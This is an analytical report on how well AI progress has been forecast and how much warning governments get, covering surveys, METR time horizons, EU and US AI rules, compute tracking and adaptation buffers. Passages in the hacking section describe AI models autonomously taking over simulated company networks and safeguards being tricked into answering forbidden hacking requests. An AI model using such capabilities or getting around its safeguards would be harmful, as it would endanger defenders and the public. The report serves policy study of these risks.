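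Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study which found that the compute a network needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for a transformative model, because it would have to do much more than one well-defined task. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by then, and algorithms seem to have improved faster on harder ones. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with this, since the gain from switching to transformers grew with scale.

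Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky seems right that 2050 was too late.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI would only need to automate AI research, which should be easier than automating science in general. A corrected run of Tom Davidson's later model, which built on hers, gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts that as a success because it matches what many forecasters now expect, but agreement among forecasts doesn't show that any of them is right.

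### Promises about self-driving cars

Carmakers and technology firms promised driverless cars by dates that proved years too early, even though they could see the lidar sensors, the neural networks and their own test cars.

| Promise | What was in service by then |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 Waymo gave volunteers rides near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
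| Nissan, 2013: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Driver aids that a person had to supervise |
| Ford, 2016: a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | None from Ford, whose partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | None from its company Cruise, which opened to the public in 2022 |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None from Tesla, which began its taxi service in 2025 |

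Brin's forecast was the most accurate of these. It was three years too early, measured against Waymo's first public driverless service in October 2020. Musk's million taxis are at least six years late.

These forecasts were also promises by companies that wanted investors, engineers and friendly regulators, and later dates would have attracted fewer of them. The table lists the dates firms gave in public, which may be earlier than the dates their engineers believed.

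### Named tasks in surveys

Researchers who answer anonymous surveys have less reason to exaggerate. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed about 350 machine learning researchers on when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The dates below are the years by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of doing each task.

| Task | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | About 1 year too late |
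| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 | Too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do so in 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | About 2059 | AI systems settled famous open problems in 2026 | About 33 years too late |

The last row slightly overstates what AI has done, because the survey also required the system to choose its own theorems and to do all this routinely. The researchers were still decades too pessimistic about a task that needed new methods, and they were too optimistic about one that needed a robot's hands.

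When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the respondents' forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But their forecast for AI that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap makes little sense and suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

The 2023 respondents also gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By early 2026, AI agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. That is a harder job, so the predicted date was at least two years too late.

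There is no comparable survey of structural biologists from before AlphaFold 2. Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, said in 2020 that the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted. This is weaker evidence than a forecast date written down beforehand, because people remember their expectations imperfectly after a surprise.

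In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most biosecurity experts forecast that AI wouldn't reach a threshold they considered critical until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The institute also found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, underestimated it most.

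### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Many recent forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly her forecast went out of date. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and she expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 for the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long, but the model completed 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

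A panel of experts and superforecasters had a similar result that spring with a stricter measure, the horizon at 80% reliability. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the speed of progress. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the pace, a development the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 32 months.

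In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It made three estimates, by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. For the third, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. He put the automated coder at 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

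The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same few people chose the uncertain numbers in all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

Three months later METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI assistance alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would prefer AI working alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In December 2025 the group's new model had forecast full automation of coding, an easier milestone, for about 2032, three to five years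 later than the group had previously forecast.

According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, other forecasters followed the same pattern, mostly moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast time horizons from compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If compute also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers need it for experiments, then halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower compute growth after about 2028. On those plans, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend continued. It would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on that trend.

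A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the doublings they require happen after it begins. Suppose horizons double twice a year for three years and once a year after that. A milestone six doublings away is still reached on time, in year 3, but one ten doublings away is reached in year 7 instead of year 5.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that extra research labour, human or AI, does not speed up algorithmic progress, so their forecast excludes the acceleration METR now attributes mostly to AI. Compute growth had also shown no sign of slowing by late 2026. The 2033 date therefore looks too late, at least for tasks like those in METR's tests.

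The panel that underestimated time horizons also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

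| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | Month-long software tasks, half the time | 2033 if compute slows |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | Median 2050 |
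| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | Median 2047 |

The 2050 and 2047 medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups put the chance of that at 80%. Taken at face value, the experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Different definitions and assumptions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The panel's AGI has to be affordable and on sale, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists, while Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But the two groups still disagree, because AI that does all white-collar work would come close to the panel's definition, and the experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

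### Do forecasts run late on demonstrations and early on deployment?

The promises about cars concerned deployment, and all of them gave dates that were too early. Most forecasts about tests and demonstrations gave dates that were too late, as did IBM's 2015 forecast for matching human transcribers. The exceptions include forecasts about laundry and forecasts from AI 2027.

This is too little evidence to establish a rule. All the deployment forecasts here concern driverless cars, and firms that compete for the same investors tend to copy each other's dates, so the five promises are closer to one observation than to five. Many of the demonstration forecasts whose dates were too late also share a cause, the unexpectedly fast progress of language models. The pattern may also reflect who made the forecasts, because the deployment dates came mostly from companies with something to sell, while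 the demonstration dates came from researchers and forecasters. A fair test would ask the same people to predict when a capability will be demonstrated and when it will be deployed, and would repeat this for many capabilities.

Somewhat better evidence supports the expectation that forecasters predict cheaper hardware more accurately than new ideas. Moravec's forecast of the price of computing was close, and Cotra's forecasts were close for chips and spending but far off for algorithms. AlphaFold 2, which depended on a new network design, surprised people who had followed the field for decades. Hardware forecasts can still fail when the price depends on orders that may not come, as Ibeo's lidar forecast did.

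## How much warning the lags give governments

A government can prepare for a capability without knowing exactly when it will arrive, as long as it notices early enough that something is coming. The warning time is the part of the lag that is left once somebody has noticed:

warning time = lag − time taken to recognise the signal

Governments have enough warning only if the time left after they recognise a signal is longer than the time they need to put a measure into force. Suppose a new chip will lead to a capability in regular use three years later, and officials take one year to work out what the chip means. They then have two years left, so a law that takes three years to bring into force would come a year late.

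Recognising the signal a year sooner would help as much as passing the law a year faster. But officials who react sooner usually have weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots, cites an older version of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences and hardest to control once they are obvious.

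A government can partly avoid the dilemma by splitting its response. Suppose research, drafting and consultation take two of the law's three years, and passing it takes the third. Officials could start drafting as soon as the chip appears, then wait for a demonstration before asking for a vote. If the demonstration comes at the end of year two, the law is ready at the end of year three, just in time. If no demonstration comes, officials will have wasted some drafting work but won't have regulated anything.

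### Which signals to watch

A new input tends to give an early but vague warning. Nvidia released CUDA five years before AlexNet, but an official who noticed it would have had no more reason to prepare for image recognition than for better weather forecasts. A later demonstration gives a precise warning, and the time left depends on how fast the capability spreads. Driverless cars completed a race in 2007, 13 years before the public could hail one, whereas DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 less than eight months after announcing the model's contest result.

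Inputs also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Signal | Visible to outsiders? | Points to a particular capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, makers announce and sell them | Hardly, since the same chips can train almost any model |
| Data centres | Yes, they are large and use a lot of power | Hardly, but they show who will be able to train large models, and roughly when |
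| Datasets | Yes for public ones such as ImageNet, rarely for companies' own | Often for labelled data, hardly for web text |
| Sensors | Yes, once they are on sale | Fairly well, since a lidar has only so many uses |
| Software tools | Yes if they are public, no if a company keeps them | Well for Lean, hardly for CUDA |
| Algorithms | Only after publication | Poorly for the transformer, which can write text and transcribe speech |
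| Tests of finished models | Only if the developer allows them | Very well |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains why compute is the easiest input for a government to track. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place. Officials can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and a few companies control the most difficult steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to track because anyone who has a copy can make another. The paper suggests that cloud companies and developers could report large training runs, and that governments could keep an international register of AI chips.

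A register of large chip clusters would mostly show scale. A data centre that takes one or two years to build gives about that much notice that its owner will be able to train bigger models, but it doesn't show whether those models will be good at chemistry or hacking. Even this notice can be short, as xAI built Colossus in 122 days. The paper acknowledges that some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute, and the register would miss these.

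Officials can also see a signal without recognising it. Liu points out that the standard statistics on industrial robots count machines per 10,000 factory workers but don't record which tasks the machines have taken over. If robots start carrying goods around a warehouse while people still pick and pack them, the employment figures may not change. A labour ministry that relies on those figures could miss the change for years after deployment, when no warning time is left.

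### How long governments take to respond

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, three years and three months after it was proposed.

Many of the Act's duties start much later than the Act itself. The rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, Liu gives the date as 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

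The amendment that moved these dates passed much faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from a larger package and fast-tracked it to beat that deadline. So the EU can legislate in months when it has to, although postponing duties is easier than agreeing on them.

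American federal laws on AI have also been slow to pass, including uncontroversial ones. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents. Several of the enacted ones took more than a year to pass. The slowest example in the paper, on a research fellowship in flood forecasting, took 664 days, and a law on training government buyers to understand AI took 445. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. These laws are only examples. The paper doesn't give an average, and even an average would leave out bills that never passed.

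The executive branch can act faster than the legislature, but often with weaker measures. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes an example from North Carolina, where the executive could inventory government AI systems and set up teams to oversee them on its own authority. Public enforcement needed the legislature, where two bills with enforcement provisions stayed in committee.

The federal government took a similar step on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Taking part is voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement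 last month* (2026) reports that the period of government access requested before release was cut from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the signed order.

Presidents can also undo such orders quickly. According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to test their models and report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

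The fastest response came ten days after the June order. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, days after releasing Fable 5.

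Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, outsiders could not judge who was right because the government had not published its order. The model returned in July with the government involved, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

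| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Planned start, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| US law on flood-forecasting fellowships | Proposal | Enactment | 22 months |
| EU amendment delaying those duties | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
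| US voluntary framework for frontier models | Order, June 2026 | Deadline, August 2026 | 2 months |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter, 12 June 2026 | Models offline, 12 June 2026 | Hours |

All of these figures understate the response time, because somebody had to recognise a problem and write a first draft before the count began. The voluntary framework may not belong in the table, because companies can ignore it and Liu counts a response only once it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers real support.

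Companies can also change their own rules quickly. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks went through five versions between February and July 2026. Quick changes can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research, partly because competitors had made no such promise.

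### Adaptation buffers

When criminals can misuse a capability, the important date is when the first of them get it, which can be long before it is widely used. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

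Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time, which keeps getting more expensive to reach. A government that wants to know who is leading in AI has this kind of target and can watch the few companies with the largest computers. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a known virus. Because such an ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, a government worried about it has to watch more people every year.

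*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute for training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that within two years the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule covering every model as good as GPT-3 would have applied to one company at first and to dozens four years later.

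Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by what they prevent. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving away passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training employees and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can reduce the damage if the attack succeeds, for instance by keeping some false documents among the real ones.

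Some preparations need more specific warning than others. Spare equipment and a repair plan help a power company recover from an attack whatever software the attackers used, so the company can start preparing them after only a vague signal. Nobody can design a filter against a particular kind of attack until they know what that attack looks like. Governments could therefore respond to early signals with general measures and leave specialised ones for later.

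### Should governments restrict access instead?

Some people think relying on preparation is too risky. In a paper Toner discusses, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for keeping dangerous AI away from malicious people altogether. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting the trained parameters of dangerous models from theft, and building in safeguards against misuse. The case for this is strongest for biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill millions and nobody can promise that vaccines and screening will be ready in time.

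Toner accepts the danger but doubts that such controls can last. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI controls would have to expand in the same way, she argues, because a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Governments would have to intrude further into people's lives each year, and the controls would still become less effective.

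This argument is good against permanent controls but much weaker against temporary ones, which Toner supports. She approves of companies keeping new models private for a time, because this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, by letting governments start preparing earlier. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short if several threats arrive at once, or if somebody finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking.

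Safeguards can give governments some extra time, but they sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten tricks on Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, which should catch some of these people. But neither safeguard affects someone who has downloaded another company's model.

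For biological weapons, a physical bottleneck may be easier to control than the model. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker may still need no matter how good the AI becomes. The cost of copying a model doesn't affect this screening.

### Hacking in 2026

Hacking was governments' first real test of an adaptation buffer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. No model could complete its hardest short exercises until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

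AISI had also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and was also the first to take over AISI's second simulated network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The Decoder adds that the newest results were so far above earlier trends that reliable forecasts became difficult.

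The test network was easier to attack than most real targets because AISI gave the models access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. The April result was an early warning only for well-defended companies, since the model could already attack badly defended ones.

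GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can build similar exploits, came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The time that each signal left before then was:

| Signal or response | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| First model solves one of AISI's expert exercises | April 2025 | About 16 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Under 5 months |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | About 3 months |
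| Deadline for the voluntary framework | 1 August 2026 | About 1 month |

The best-placed defenders used the time well. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI offered approved defenders a specialised model. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to the title of a post listed in the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*.

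Hospitals, water companies and ports had a harder time. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, explain that these organisations often have old systems and too few security staff. A hospital with nobody to run a powerful model gains little from access to it. These organisations also can't install every fix at once, because a faulty update can stop the whole system working, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at many airports in 2024.

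Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help most, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending over $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems, and it tests the tools on digital copies of hospitals. But Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that they expected open-weight models to trail the frontier by about eight months, and for sophisticated exploits the gap turned out to be more than three months shorter.

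Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its most vulnerable systems. If it began when it heard about Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would finish in April 2027, about seven months after GLM-5.3 became available. If it had begun in April 2025, when a model first solved an expert exercise, it would have finished over four months before GLM-5.3 became available. The earlier signal was much less dramatic, so few hospital managers would have spent money because of it. But they could have justified the basic measures that AISI recommends, such as installing updates promptly and controlling who has access to what, because these also protect against human attackers.

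No government could have made a law on the scale of the EU's in five months. The American framework was due in time, but it was voluntary and covered what developers do before a release. It could not stop a Chinese company from publishing GLM-5.3. So the useful responses in those five months came mostly from companies already working on software security. To respond in time, governments would have had to act on the weaker signals of 2025.

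### Progress without new chips

The lags give warning only if there is a signal to notice. Forethought describes a case in which the most visible signals, new chip orders and building sites, would be absent. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they might improve the software so quickly that much more capable models appeared within months, on chips that companies already owned.

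Even ordinary software progress weakens rules based on compute. Suppose a government requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP because a dangerous capability needs that much. Forethought estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months. After two years, the same capability would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the reporting limit. If AI researchers made efficiency double every two months, the capability would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a four-thousandth of the limit, and far more developers could reach it without reporting their training runs.

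A government could still use a chip register to identify which companies to watch. Forethought expects the fixed supply of computing power to limit how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and each new model would take time to train, so the companies with the most chips would probably get there first. The register wouldn't show when their progress was speeding up, though.

The companies hold that information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have attempted the calculation without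 the disclosure.

Companies can also misread their own evidence. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether AI was automating its research and found the conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility of research speeding up a great deal before AI could do all of it. By November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already doubled in speed.

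Outside checks also take time. In the 11 weeks that METR needed, a developer working at twice the old speed makes 22 weeks' worth of progress, so an inspection that was once quick enough may now be too slow. A government that relied on inspections would need continuous inspections and a legal right to the data. The June order provides neither, and 30 days of access before a release comes too late to reveal how a company has been using the model in its own research.

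Forethought's objection to relying on chips alone is therefore strong. But such progress could still give some warning, since the first signs should appear in companies' research data before they appear in released models.

### Acting on expected progress

Responding before a change happens can gain time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The company would reach it if its models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

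Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as previously took two. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined annual gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, so one unusually good model isn't enough to count as a doubling.

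On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while the policy measures overall capability.

A developer can save a lot of time by acting when it expects faster progress, instead of waiting for results to confirm it. Suppose progress will double in month 12, a developer needs six months of results to be sure of it, and better security takes nine months to build. A developer that waits for the results starts building in month 18 and is ready in month 27, 15 months late. One that expects the doubling by month 3 and starts then is ready in month 12. If the expectation is wrong, the developer has paid for security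 it didn't need yet.

An expectation is also easier to manipulate than a measurement. A company could announce one early to look responsible or delay it to avoid the burden, and outsiders would find it hard to prove either. Much also depends on what happens when a threshold is crossed. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company might have had to stop training. It now plans to work on much stronger security, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, test its models' behaviour more systematically and publish the findings for outside review.

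A government could write the same wording into law, so that a developer's duties began when it expected faster progress. Somebody would then have to decide whether the expectation was reasonable, using evidence that the developer holds and may want to keep secret. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.
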